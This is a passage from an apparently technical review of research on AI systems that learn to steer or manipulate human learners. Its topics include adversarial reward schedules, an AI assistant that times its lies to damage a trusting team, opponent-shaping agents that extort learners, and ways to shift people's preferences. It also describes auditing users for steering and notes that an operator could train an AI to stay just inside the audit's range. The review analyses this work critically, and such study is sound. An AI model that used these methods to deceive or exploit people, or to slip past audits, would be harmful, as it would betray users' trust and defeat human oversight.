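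Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70% with an even split. They did not test people on a simple handmade schedule, such as one that puts most of the target's rewards at the start, so the experiment does not show how much the fitted model contributed. Indirect evidence suggests that it contributed a lot. In simulations, an adversary trained against Q-learners steered them to the target 73.4% of the time, but steered the model of human players there only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the human model steered Q-learners to the target only 55.2% of the time.

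### Errors, profits and fairness

In the second task, participants had to press a key when they saw one kind of image and hold back when they saw another. The first kind appeared in 90% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change when the rare images appeared, but not how many there were. It planned the order using a model based on 770 people who had seen the images in random order, and it did not react to individual participants.

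Against this schedule, 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under the random order. The adversary spread the rare images over the whole task but put more of them near the end, when people were more likely to make errors. Putting them all there would have been less effective, because people would have stayed alert for a short, intense stretch. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone with 32 or more errors in both conditions, which may have hidden part of the effect by removing the people the adversary harmed most.

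The third task comes closest to a repeated game. Over ten rounds, the participant played an investor and the AI played a trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units and chose how much to hand over. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the AI returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it. Because the amount triples, both players can gain if the investor expects a decent repayment.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a learner model to data from 232 people who played with a trustee that chose its repayments at random. They then trained two adversaries against this model, one to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal. They tested the first on 209 people and the second on 155.

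The profit-seeking adversary began with high repayments to gain trust, then cut them sharply. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75% to encourage them. It repaid nothing in the last round, when future trust no longer had value. It earned significantly more than both the random trustee and the fair adversary. But the random trustee is a weak comparison because it gave back half of what it received on average, regardless of how much people invested. An AI could beat it partly by repaying less, which takes no skill at building trust.

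The fair adversary also had to plan. If the investor gives x units, equal earnings in that round require the AI to return a share of 2/3 − 10/(3x), which is one third when x is 10 and one half when x is 20. When x is below 5, the investor earns more than the AI in that round even if the AI returns nothing. The adversary therefore made large repayments early on to raise investment, and later repaid in proportion to what it received. People invested more as the game went on, and the final gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with either of the other trustees.

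The same technique led to an unequal or a more equal result depending on the objective the researchers gave the AI. Under the definition used here, the fair version still counts as manipulation if the investors did not know they were being steered, even though many of them might have endorsed the goal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later used the bandit and trust tasks to test language models instead of people (*Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, 2025).

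### Spending a team's trust

In the trust game, people could see how much the AI returned. An AI that gives advice can be harder to judge, because even an honest adviser sometimes makes mistakes. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied an AI assistant that exploited this difficulty. They put 75 university students into 25 teams of three, and each team answered 25 trivia questions with the assistant. After discussing their answers, the students divided influence points among themselves and the AI. Each team's score came from the points it had given to whoever answered correctly, so it did best by learning whom to trust.

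For the first ten rounds, the assistant was accurate 75% of the time. In the remaining 15, it planned when to lie to damage the team. A lie hurts most when the team gives the assistant many points, but if the team catches the lie, it will give the assistant fewer points later. When the assistant lied, it backed the answer of the student with the best record so far, provided that student was wrong in that round.

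Musaffar and colleagues compared two models of trust. The first is a formula from psychology in which an assistant with s correct answers and f wrong ones has an average trust level of

(1 + w_s × s) / (2 + w_s × s + w_f × f)

The weights w_s and w_f set how strongly people react to successes and failures. If the assistant has been right eight times and wrong twice, and both weights are 1, trust is 0.75, and one more wrong answer lowers it to 0.69. If failures count three times as much as successes, the same record gives a trust of 0.56, which another wrong answer lowers to 0.47. Musaffar and colleagues estimated separate weights for trust in people and trust in the AI, then scaled each student's trust values to add up to 1. The second model is a small neural network that predicts the allocation of points from the last five rounds and the current one.

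The network predicted teams' point allocations more accurately than the psychological formula did, and the assistant that planned with the network did more damage. It significantly lowered the scores of its 13 teams compared with their first ten rounds (P < 0.01). The assistant that used the formula faced 12 teams, and the fall in their scores was not significant (P = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (P < 0.05).

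A better model of people therefore seems to make an AI more dangerous, but the two assistants also had different objectives, and one planned for the whole game while the other looked five rounds ahead. Bad advice from a trusted source would lower a team's score whatever its timing. No team faced an assistant that lied without planning, so the experiment does not show how much of the damage came from choosing the right moments.

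Teams gave steadily fewer points to the network-guided assistant's answers as it attacked, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent the harm. The students also failed to learn which of their own teammates was most reliable. They had immediate feedback after each question. People who find out much later whether advice was good, or never do, would have less chance to respond. The model would also be harder to build in those settings, since building it requires knowing which answers were correct.

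### When the model of the person is wrong

How much an AI loses from a wrong model depends on the game. In the EWA simulations with two candidate sets of parameters, one set was correct and the other differed from it by only 0.1 in both κ and δ. Even so, the AI kept only about a third of its gain from planning in the coordination game and two thirds in the zero-sum game, but almost all of it in the anti-coordination game.

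The last two results make sense because the AI has to predict individual moves in the zero-sum game, where small errors add up, while in the anti-coordination game it mainly has to keep targeting the high end and wait. The loss in the coordination game is more surprising, since showing green should teach either kind of driver to drive. The human's gain from the AI's planning also fell in that game, from 0.081 to 0.002, so a misjudged attempt to help can leave the person worse off too.

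People will differ from a model by much more than these two candidates did from each other. In the swapped bandit tests, an adversary built for the wrong kind of learner kept only a fifth to a third of its influence beyond an even split. An adversary also searches for unusual situations in which people are easy to steer, and the network may predict badly there because it was trained on people's behaviour in ordinary situations. Researchers call this extrapolation error. To limit it, Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks, with three to ten units. They also suggest retraining the network on people's responses to the adversary and repeating this until the desired behaviour appears.

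Retraining would help with a further weakness. A model fitted to people who have no reason for suspicion contains nothing about what they do once they think that someone is steering them. The students who resisted extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma responded to the division of the payoffs as well as to their own rewards. A network trained on random repayments would have little opportunity to learn such a reaction. (Agents can also learn to shape a counterpart without building an explicit model of it.)

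An AI with a wrong model of the human can leave them worse off than if it had steered them successfully. Suppose the AI in the product-launch game expects the human to give up the high end, but the human is determined to stay. The AI may keep fighting for the high end because its model predicts that the human is about to yield. Both companies then lose 1 in every round, whereas the mass market would have cost the human only 0.5.

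### Auditing a reward schedule

The adversary in the bandit task gave both squares the same number of rewards, so checking the totals would not reveal the steering. George, Iyer and colleagues propose looking for it in people's behaviour instead in *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper. They fit a recurrent network with only four units and study its fixed points. A fixed point is the preference at which the network would settle if the same event, such as choosing one option and getting no reward, kept happening.

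In the bandit task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices was −0.24 under ordinary schedules and 1.11 under adversarial ones. If these figures are log-odds, like the paper's measure of susceptibility, the chance of choosing the option rises from 44% to 75%, so people steered by the adversary would keep favouring an option after it stopped giving rewards. The equivalent value for holding back in the key-pressing task also changed sign, from −2.81 to 1.32.

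George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes a person's whole pattern of decisions, not just individual choices. This conclusion is stronger than needed to explain the results. A network fitted to an adversarial schedule receives different sequences of rewards, so its fixed points could move even if people kept the same learning rule.

They also report that a person's initial fixed point predicts their susceptibility (r = −0.60), and that 36% of people resisted. If susceptibility means the change from that initial value, part of this correlation would arise automatically, because someone whose first measurement happens to be low will tend to show a larger rise later. The reported slope of −0.86 is close to the −1 that would result if people's final values were unrelated to their starting values.

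The proposed audit fits a small network to each user's activity logs, finds the fixed point after an unrewarded choice, and flags users whose fixed point drifts outside the normal range. The audit needs no access to the system that sets the rewards. However, a user's behaviour may also drift because an option has really improved, and a threshold that flags 1% of unsteered users would wrongly flag 10,000 in every million. An operator who knew about the audit could train its AI to keep users just inside the normal range.

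An auditor who could see the rewards on both options, including those that users missed, could test more directly whether the schedule reacts to the user. If it does not, an option should carry a reward about equally often whether or not the user is likely to choose it. The bandit adversary broke this pattern by placing the other square's rewards on trials when people were unlikely to choose that square. A user's own history doesn't include the missed rewards, so the auditor would have to get them from the operator.

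## Training agents to influence how others learn

The adversaries in the bandit and trust tasks planned against a model of human learning that researchers had fitted beforehand. In opponent shaping, an agent adjusts its policy during training to account for how its behaviour changes what the other player learns. In almost all opponent-shaping research, programs play against other programs, and only a few studies of related methods have involved people.

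### Looking one learning step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach with a method called LOLA. A LOLA agent calculates how a naive learner will update its policy to raise its payoff, and accounts for that update when changing its own policy.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the agent's and the learner's policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. The agent tries to increase its payoff after the learner's next step:

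V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

The step size η sets how far the learner moves. If the steps are small and each policy is a single number, the agent changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

A naive learner uses only the term before the plus sign. LOLA adds the effect of the agent's policy on the other learner's next update, multiplied by how much a change in that learner's policy affects the agent's expected return.

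In the U/D game, for example, suppose the AI plays D with probability q and the learner plays R with probability h. The AI's expected payoff is 1 + 2h − q and the learner's is 1 − q − h + 2qh. A naive AI always lowers q, because each unit of q reduces its payoff by 1. But raising q by one unit also adds 2η to the learner's next step towards R, and each unit of h raises the AI's payoff by 2. The LOLA update to q is therefore proportional to −1 + 4η. If η is above 1/4, the AI moves towards D, the action that teaches the learner to play R.

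Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using payoffs from −3 to 0. If we add 3 to each payoff, which doesn't change the game, each player gets 1 when both defect and 2 when both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. On this scale, two naive learners learned to defect and so got 1.01 each. Two LOLA agents got 1.96 each, mostly by learning tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the agent got 1.72 and the learner 1.46, so both did better than two naive learners playing each other.

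### What LOLA needs to know

To calculate its update, a LOLA agent needs the learner's policy, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues tested whether agents could infer the policy from behaviour instead, using the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. LOLA agents that could read each other's policies took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer the policies, this fell to around 60%, not far above the roughly 50% expected from players who ignore colour.

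Another problem is that, outside simple games, the agent has to estimate the second derivative in the update from samples of play, and these estimates vary widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of policies matched tit-for-tat with exact calculations, but only 66% did with estimates, even when each update used 4,000 games.

LOLA also looks only one step ahead. In the U/D game with η = 0.1, its update is proportional to −0.6, so the AI moves towards U and ends up with the Nash payoff of 1. Yet if the AI played D throughout, ten learning steps would take the learner from always playing L to always playing R, and the AI would then earn 2 in every round. LOLA does not find this strategy because the gain from any single learning step is smaller than the payoff the AI gives up by playing D.

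### Whole episodes as single moves

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called M-FOS to address these problems. M-FOS treats each episode of the original game as one move in a larger game. The agent chooses a policy for the episode and receives its total payoff from the episode as the reward, and then the learner updates. After 100 such moves, the larger game starts again with a new, randomly initialized learner.

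Standard reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search can train the agent to maximize its total reward over all 100 moves. The agent doesn't need the learner's update formula, because it sees the results of many updates. In the simple games it still sees the learner's exact policy, which an AI could never see in a person, but in the Coin Game it sees only past play.

Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS earned 2.49 and the learner 0.86. M-FOS began with tit-for-tat and waited until the learner was cooperating. It then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner adjusted too slowly to find its best response to either, so it earned less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

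Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a player that saw each new policy in advance and computed the best response to it. M-FOS could no longer exploit slow learning, so it instead found a way to change which response was best for the opponent. It settled on a strategy close to the extortionate strategies of Press and Dyson and earned 2.29. With these payoffs, a policy can earn at most 2.5 from an opponent who gets at least 1.

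### Memory within and across episodes

An agent that steers a learner has to remember two things, which Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) call history and context in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which is all tit-for-tat requires. Context is how play has changed from one episode to the next, which shows how the learner is learning. M-FOS uses separate networks for the two. Khan and colleagues replaced them with SHAPER, a single recurrent network whose internal state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new learner arrives.

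To test whether context mattered, the researchers stopped the learner from learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. SHAPER detected the change and switched to exploiting the frozen policy, earning an average of 2.2, compared with 1.75 for a version without context. The researchers also used matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In two-round episodes, SHAPER won 0.5 a round and the version without context won nothing. In 100-round episodes, both won 0.5 because one long episode shows enough of the learner's behaviour.

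The table compares the three methods when each plays against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, on the same shifted scale. SHAPER's figures come from a version with a finite number of rounds and a different learning algorithm, so they are only loosely comparable with the others. In that version, M-FOS averaged 2.4 and the learner it played against averaged 0.7.

| Agent | Agent's average | Naive learner's average |
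|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| M-FOS | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| SHAPER | 2.9 | 0.2 |

The learner loses more as the methods improve, but not in every game. Khan and colleagues also used a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma where players collect Cooperate and Defect coins before they meet. A player's mix of coins sets its chance of cooperating. Two naive learners trained together got 5.56 points each per episode, while SHAPER got 22.44 and the learner it played against got 21.49. Early on, SHAPER picked up nearly all the coins, especially the Defect coins. The learner was left with Cooperate coins, earned something by using them, and kept cooperating.

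An agent can score highly against a beginner without shaping how it learns. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues found that a trained agent could stop a new learner from learning at all by reaching every coin first. They therefore recommend checking that learners still improve against an experienced agent that is not trying to shape them.

### Language models as shapers and learners

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted this approach to language models with a method they call ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model released in 2024, and each chose its action by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D".

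A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, played in five parallel games. The opponent was a naive learner that received only the rules and the previous round, and updated after each episode. The shaper also received a running count of every outcome in the trial, and updated only at the end of the trial, so its training reflected how the opponent had changed over the five episodes.

The averages per round after training were as follows. Two naive learners provide the baseline.

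| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The averages imply that the opponent cooperated while the shaper defected in at least 96% of rounds. An opponent playing its best response would have averaged at least 1 and held the shaper to at most 3.67. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. By then the opponent was probably defecting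 too rarely to discover that defection earned more.

The opponent in matching pennies also failed to protect itself, since choosing at random would have given it an average payoff of zero. But the shaper faced an unusually slow learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues had cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth of its usual value in this game, because at the usual rate the learners settled on fixed choices instead of mixing. The researchers also tuned the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent.

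The result in chicken doesn't depend on the opponent making a mistake. If one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both go straight, they lose 5 each. Two naive learners always settled on one going straight and the other swerving, but which player did which varied between runs. The shaper went straight early in training, which made swerving the opponent's best response.

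In the stag hunt, both players get 4 if they hunt stag together, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer, and nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on it, earning 1 each. When one player was a shaper, the pair reliably moved to hunting stag, and both players gained almost equally.

In the last game, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then induced nearly full cooperation, and its opponent got 2.86 instead of 1. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the shaper cooperated and the opponent defected in the predicted equilibrium. A shaper that cares equally about both players has little reason to punish a defector, because punishment lowers the total.

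Further tests suggest that these effects came from the training and not just from the extra information. A naive learner that saw a count of the current episode's outcomes still ended in mutual defection. Shaping also worked whether the opponent started out more cooperative or less cooperative, although a different layout of the instructions reduced the shaper's average in the prisoner's dilemma to 3.50. All of these tests scored the shaper against the partner it had trained with, so they do not show how well it would steer a new opponent after training.

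### When two shapers meet

A LOLA agent treats the other player as a naive learner, which is wrong if both players use LOLA. This error did no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but Lu and colleagues found that it led to frequent crashes in a harsher version of chicken. In that game, each player gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if both go straight, and a player who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, equivalent to crashing in about 86% of rounds. Going straight teaches most learners to swerve, but here each agent kept going straight as though the other would give way.

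*COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because the agents expect to shape the other player without adapting in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes the problem similarly. *LOQA* (2024) summarizes the two remedies. The first tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, and the second blends LOLA with a more stable method.

M-FOS avoids the false assumption by training against copies of itself. This training is unstable if it begins with two shapers, so Lu and colleagues began with naive partners and gradually replaced them with copies. The resulting agents averaged 1.99 each in the prisoner's dilemma, close to the payoff for mutual cooperation, and about zero in chicken, close to the payoff for mutual swerving.

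Shapers may need to train together to achieve that success. Khan and colleagues trained each shaper only against naive learners, then paired the shapers in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two SHAPER agents scored about 16 each, but when SHAPER met M-FOS they scored 7.3 and 5.1, not much different from the 5.56 that two naive learners scored. The Good Shepherd, a simpler shaper without memory, did well against SHAPER but scored zero against its own copy.

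Foerster and colleagues found no gain from anticipating LOLA's own updates. Lu and colleagues later reported that a version of M-FOS trained by evolutionary search could exploit LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, averaging 2.27 to LOLA's 0.91. The version trained by reinforcement learning got 1.97 to LOLA's 1.98, so exploiting another shaper was harder than exploiting a naive learner, at least for that training method.

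### A robot that passes blocks

In *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) tested a related method on people. A robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and the participant stacked them into a tower. Only the robot had a target tower. The robot's reward was 0 if every block was in the right place and −800 if none was.

RILI uses one network to predict the person's next strategy from the last four rounds and another to predict the reward from that strategy and the robot's movements. A policy trained on several kinds of partner then chooses movements that should lead the person to a better strategy in the next round. When the robot meets someone new, it retrains the prediction networks but keeps the policy. It picks the previously learned movement with the highest predicted reward.

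Before the study, the robot trained with four simulated ways of building a tower. Eighteen people from Virginia Tech then each built 35 towers with the robot, which used either RILI or SILI, an earlier method that assumes every partner reacts the same way. The robot earned significantly higher rewards with RILI over the last five towers, including with people whose building rule was new to it. With SILI, it often left the blocks at similar distances, which gave people no clear cue.

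The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported P value below 0.001 suggests. The test had 88 residual degrees of freedom, as expected if the last five towers from each of 18 people were treated as 90 independent observations. But towers from the same person are not independent. Also, if the groups were equal in size, only three people tried each combination of robot and building rule.

Parekh and colleagues also assigned participants the rule that the robot had to discover, such as building from the top down, because they worried that everyone would otherwise build from the bottom up. Four blocks can be arranged in only 24 orders, so if people followed the rule reliably, a robot could find the right order by trying each one once and still have 11 rounds left. The study shows that a robot can adapt its steering to a new person within a short session, but not that it needs to predict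 changes in strategy to do so.

### Influence learned from recordings

An agent can also learn to influence people without experimenting on them. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on recordings of pairs of people playing a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Offline reinforcement learning estimates the long-run value of actions from a fixed set of recordings. The version they used also lowers its estimates for actions that the data do not support.

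The agent can combine reactions from different games into a strategy that nobody had used. For example, in one recording a player puts a plate on the counter, and in another a player picks up a nearby plate. The agent learned from such recordings to leave a plate next to its human partner to get them to serve the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that the full sequence did not appear in the data.

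The first set of recordings contained 25 games of 1,200 steps. Ten people then played a total of 30 games of 400 steps with the trained agents for each kitchen layout and method. The tasks gave double rewards for certain results, such as soups delivered by the human. The agent trained with offline reinforcement learning earned more than agents that imitated the recorded players or had trained against simulated partners.

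In a second experiment with the same ten people, Hong and colleagues tried to influence each person's strategy as well as their next action. Soups made only from tomatoes were worth double. The agent inferred the person's current strategy from recent play and blocked the way to the onions until the person seemed to be heading for the tomatoes. It earned more than agents that did not separately model the person's strategy.

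Hong and colleagues tested the source of this advantage by pairing each agent with a scripted player that always picked up onions. The agents then performed about equally well, which suggests that the better agent's advantage depended on changing its partner's behaviour. Hong and colleagues also cite the rise in reward between the first and last 100 steps of each game. This is weaker evidence because the first steps include the time needed to cook the first soup, and because people may improve with practice.

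The agent was trying to raise the team's score, so both players could gain. But the recorded players it learned to influence did not know about the tomato bonus, and an agent that could speak might have told its partner. The study does not compare blocking people's way with telling them about the bonus.

### Learners that nobody can reset

M-FOS trained on simple games in batches of 4,096, with new learners in each batch. If a policy provoked a learner into permanent defection, the agent lost some reward and then faced another learner with no memory of the mistake. A person who has caught an AI cheating remembers it, so the AI can't start over with that person and try a gentler approach.

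The simulated learners also kept the same learning rule throughout training, except in tests such as the one where learning stopped. People can change how they learn when their beliefs about the opponent change, as the students in the longer extortion games did when they knew they faced a fixed computer program. A naive learner never resists steering on purpose, as some people do, so a shaper trained only on naive learners never encounters such resistance in training.

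Training on simulated people or on recordings avoids the need for resets, but the agent learns only the reactions in its data. The networks fitted to people's choices in the bandit task have the same weakness. In Hong and colleagues' second set of recordings, one player knew about the tomato bonus and so had a reason to influence the other. But the other player was responding to a person, and people may react differently when an AI keeps blocking their way.

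A company with many users cannot reset any one person, but it could treat each new user as a fresh opponent and let the AI carry over what it learned from earlier users. This would be most practical for short, similar interactions, such as haggling over a delivery fee, because each attempt would end quickly. Real people would bear the consequences of failed attempts and, unlike simulated learners, could warn one another.

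## Changes in the human's own utility function

The agents described so far take people's tastes as given, but an AI could also change how much a person values an outcome. In the U/D game, if the human came to value UR at more than the 1 they get from UL, they would play R even against U. U would still be the AI's better move, so the Nash equilibrium would move from UL to UR.

The AI can pay the human to play R. If it promises 1.01 for every R, the human gets 1.01 from UR and the AI keeps 1.99 of its 3, so both do better than at UL. If the human's preferences shifted to favor R instead, the AI would keep the full 3, and the human would get 0 by their original utility function. Changing the human's preferences would save the AI 1.01 a round, so over 100 rounds it would be cheaper than paying if it cost the AI less than 101.

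An AI that can commit to a mix of actions has less use for payments. If it plays D with probability q, up to one half, it needs to pay only 1 − 2q for each R and keeps 2 + q on average. It keeps the most when q is one half, which brings the payment to zero.

### Four changes behind one choice

A person who used to play L may start playing R because of a payment, a shift in preferences, or a change in beliefs. For example, they may now expect the AI to play D, or wrongly think that their payoff at UR is 2. In other games, the cause may be a new reference point, the payoff a person treats as normal. They experience anything above it as a gain and anything below it as a loss.

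| What changed | How it affects the human in the U/D game | What would bring back L |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | R now pays 1.01 more | The AI stops paying |
| Belief | They expect D, or a better payoff from UR | They see the AI's actual moves and what UR pays |
| Reference point | No effect, because both actions pay either 0 or 1 and they prefer whichever is likelier to pay 1 | (does not apply) |
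| Preference shift | They enjoy R itself | Neither better information nor an end to payments |

An AI that only observes R cannot tell which of these happened. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that methods for inferring preferences from behaviour also pick up beliefs, moods and biases. An AI using such a method might conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. They also cite earlier proofs that it is impossible in general to learn a person's biases from behaviour.

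An experimenter could narrow down the cause by stopping the payments and showing the human what the AI actually plays. Even then, a person who kept playing R might just be slow to adjust, since learners can keep responding to old payments for a long time. An AI whose only objective is to get the human to play R doesn't need to run these tests.

Even perfect knowledge of a person's choices would not reveal their whole utility function. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that a player's choices depend only on the differences in utility between their own actions. If each U the AI played lowered the human's utility by 5, whatever the human did, the human's choices would stay the same. An AI that fitted a utility function to those choices could steer the human accurately without any sign that playing U was hurting them.

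### Paying for a choice

If the two players value goods differently, a transfer can be worth more to the recipient than to the giver. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh, 2025) studies this in games where each outcome yields amounts of several goods. The leader announces an action and offers some of its own goods if the follower responds in a particular way. The paper calls this payoff manipulation, but the follower sees the offer and can refuse it, so it is steering without manipulation in the sense used here.

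In one game, the follower values the first of two goods at 0.8 a unit and the leader values it at 0.4. Without a payment, the follower picks a response worth 1 to them over another worth 0.68. Offering the follower 0.4 units of the first good to choose the other response makes up the 0.32 difference and reduces the leader's utility by only 0.16. The leader's utility is 1.4 after the payment, compared with 1 in a game without payments.

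The leader does not know the follower's weights at first, but each answer narrows them down. If the follower accepts a whole unit of the first good, they must value it at 0.5 or more. If they refuse 0.3 units, they must value it at less than 0.89. The leader has to decide how long to keep testing. Suppose an accepted offer already earns the leader 1.2 a round, and a riskier one would earn 1.4 if accepted and 0.1 if refused. At even odds, the riskier offer is worse on average for a single round. It becomes worthwhile with six or more rounds left, because the leader can repeat it if it works and return to the old offer if it doesn't.

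Srisawad and colleagues' main method makes this kind of calculation. In a 40-round simulation of the game above, it lowered its offers until the follower refused one in round 3. It soon stopped experimenting and settled on a payment somewhat higher than necessary, so the follower kept a little of the gain.

Srisawad and colleagues describe their approach as promoting mutually beneficial outcomes, but an offer only has to match what the follower would get from its best response to the leader's announced action. With the smallest payment the follower will accept, it gains nothing over that response. A leader that can pay might announce an action that leaves the follower with poor alternatives, then offer only slightly more than those alternatives are worth. The follower could end up worse off than if payments were impossible.

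Paying helped the leader in only about 30–40% of randomly generated games with two or three goods. The simulated follower also accepts any offer that is at least as good as the alternative. Srisawad and colleagues acknowledge that a follower who was also learning might refuse an offer to get a better one. A person who dislikes unequal splits might refuse too.

### Learning what someone wants by paying them

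Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar proved that a leader who can only choose its own moves cannot secure the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner without knowing the learner's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that payments remove this kind of obstacle. Their principal watches the players without joining the game, pays them according to their actions and learns their utilities from how they respond.

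The principal can estimate how much more the learner values one action than another by treating the payments as moves in a zero-sum game. It tries to keep the learner's total reward as low as possible while the learner tries to raise it. In equilibrium, the payments exactly cancel the differences in how the learner values the actions. If the payment for R has to be 1 higher than the payment for L on average, the learner must value L at 1 more than R. The number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so an estimate ten times as precise takes about 100 times as many rounds. Simply raising the payment for R until the learner switches from L does not work reliably, because a no-regret learner's choices also depend on what the principal paid in earlier rounds.

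*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to a mediator who sees only the outcome of each round. The mediator learns the players' utilities, works out which equilibrium suits it best and steers them there with payments and recommended actions. Its average payment shrinks towards zero, but the guarantee is weak because the bound after T rounds is proportional to T^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes about 256 times as many rounds.

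The payments can fade because the players have no reason to leave an equilibrium once they reach it. In a stag hunt, for example, neither player gains by abandoning a joint hunt. But at UR in the original U/D game, the human could always earn 1 more by returning to L. The AI would have to keep paying the human for as long as it wanted them to play R, whereas a lasting preference shift would keep them playing R without payments.

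Both results assume that players learn separately for each signal they receive and have low regret under each one. An algorithm can be built to do this, but nobody has shown that people do.

### Reference points that move

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on risky choices, describes how a reference point affects decisions. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulate people with its standard parameters. If r is the reference point, the value of a payoff x is:

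(x − r)^0.88 when x is at least r

−2.25 × (r − x)^0.88 when x is below r

A loss therefore weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size, and extra units matter less the further the outcome x is from the reference point r. The theory also includes a formula for how people distort probabilities. With these parameters, they treat a 10% chance of a gain roughly like a 19% chance, and a 90% chance like 71%.

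Waldner and colleagues' version of the stag hunt shows the effect of the reference point. A player who hunts stag gets 3 if the other player joins in and 0 otherwise. A player who hunts hare gets 2 if the other player hunts stag and 1 otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, we include loss aversion but leave out the exponent and the distorted probabilities. A person with a reference point of 0 sees no losses and hunts stag if they think the other player is more than 50% likely to join. A person with a reference point between 1 and 2 needs to be more than 69% sure, because a failed stag hunt now counts as a loss.

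In a stag hunt, two players who have been hunting hare together are used to a payoff of 1, so they are harder to coax into hunting stag than players who are used to getting nothing. This is true even though the payoffs and beliefs are the same in both cases. An AI could in principle steer someone by changing what they are used to earning.

Waldner and colleagues let the simulated human's reference point follow its own past rewards, the opponent's past rewards or the value it expected from the game. In the two versions based on past rewards, the reference point moved 5% of the way towards the latest reward in each round, so it adjusted halfway to a lasting change in about 14 rounds. The AI was a Q-learner that maximized its average reward. One simulated human also used a form of Q-learning but chose according to prospect theory. Another knew the payoffs from the start and assumed that the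 opponent would best-respond to the human's choice. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds, and the researchers tested players with no memory of earlier moves and players that remembered the last two rounds.

Pure equilibria, in which nobody randomizes, mostly persisted. The AI and the learning human both defected in the prisoner's dilemma, and most pairings in the stag hunt ended up hunting stag. This fits an earlier result by Leclerc, which Waldner and colleagues build on. When the reference point equals the payoff a player expects in equilibrium, pure equilibria don't change, but mixed ones can. If a player is certain of each action's payoff, a new reference point cannot make the smaller payoff look better than the larger one.

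Prospect theory had the largest effect in Ochs' game, where in some settings it changed nearly half of the simulated human's choices, compared with less than 10% in the other games for which Waldner and colleagues report a rate. The first player gets 4 if both choose their first action and 1 if both choose their second, while the second player gets 1 whenever the choices differ. The game has only a mixed equilibrium, in which the second player chooses their first action 20% of the time under ordinary utility. Leclerc puts this at about 5% under prospect theory. But play did not settle at the predicted equilibrium. The second player chose their first action about 10 or 20% of the time in some pairings and about half the time in others.

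Another game, Crawford's counterexample, gives weaker evidence than Waldner and colleagues suggest. They report that every pairing settled on pure strategies and take this as confirmation that players with prospect-theory preferences cannot find the mixed equilibrium. But with the printed payoffs, each player has one action that is better whatever the other does, so ordinary players would also settle on pure strategies, as the two ordinary AIs did.

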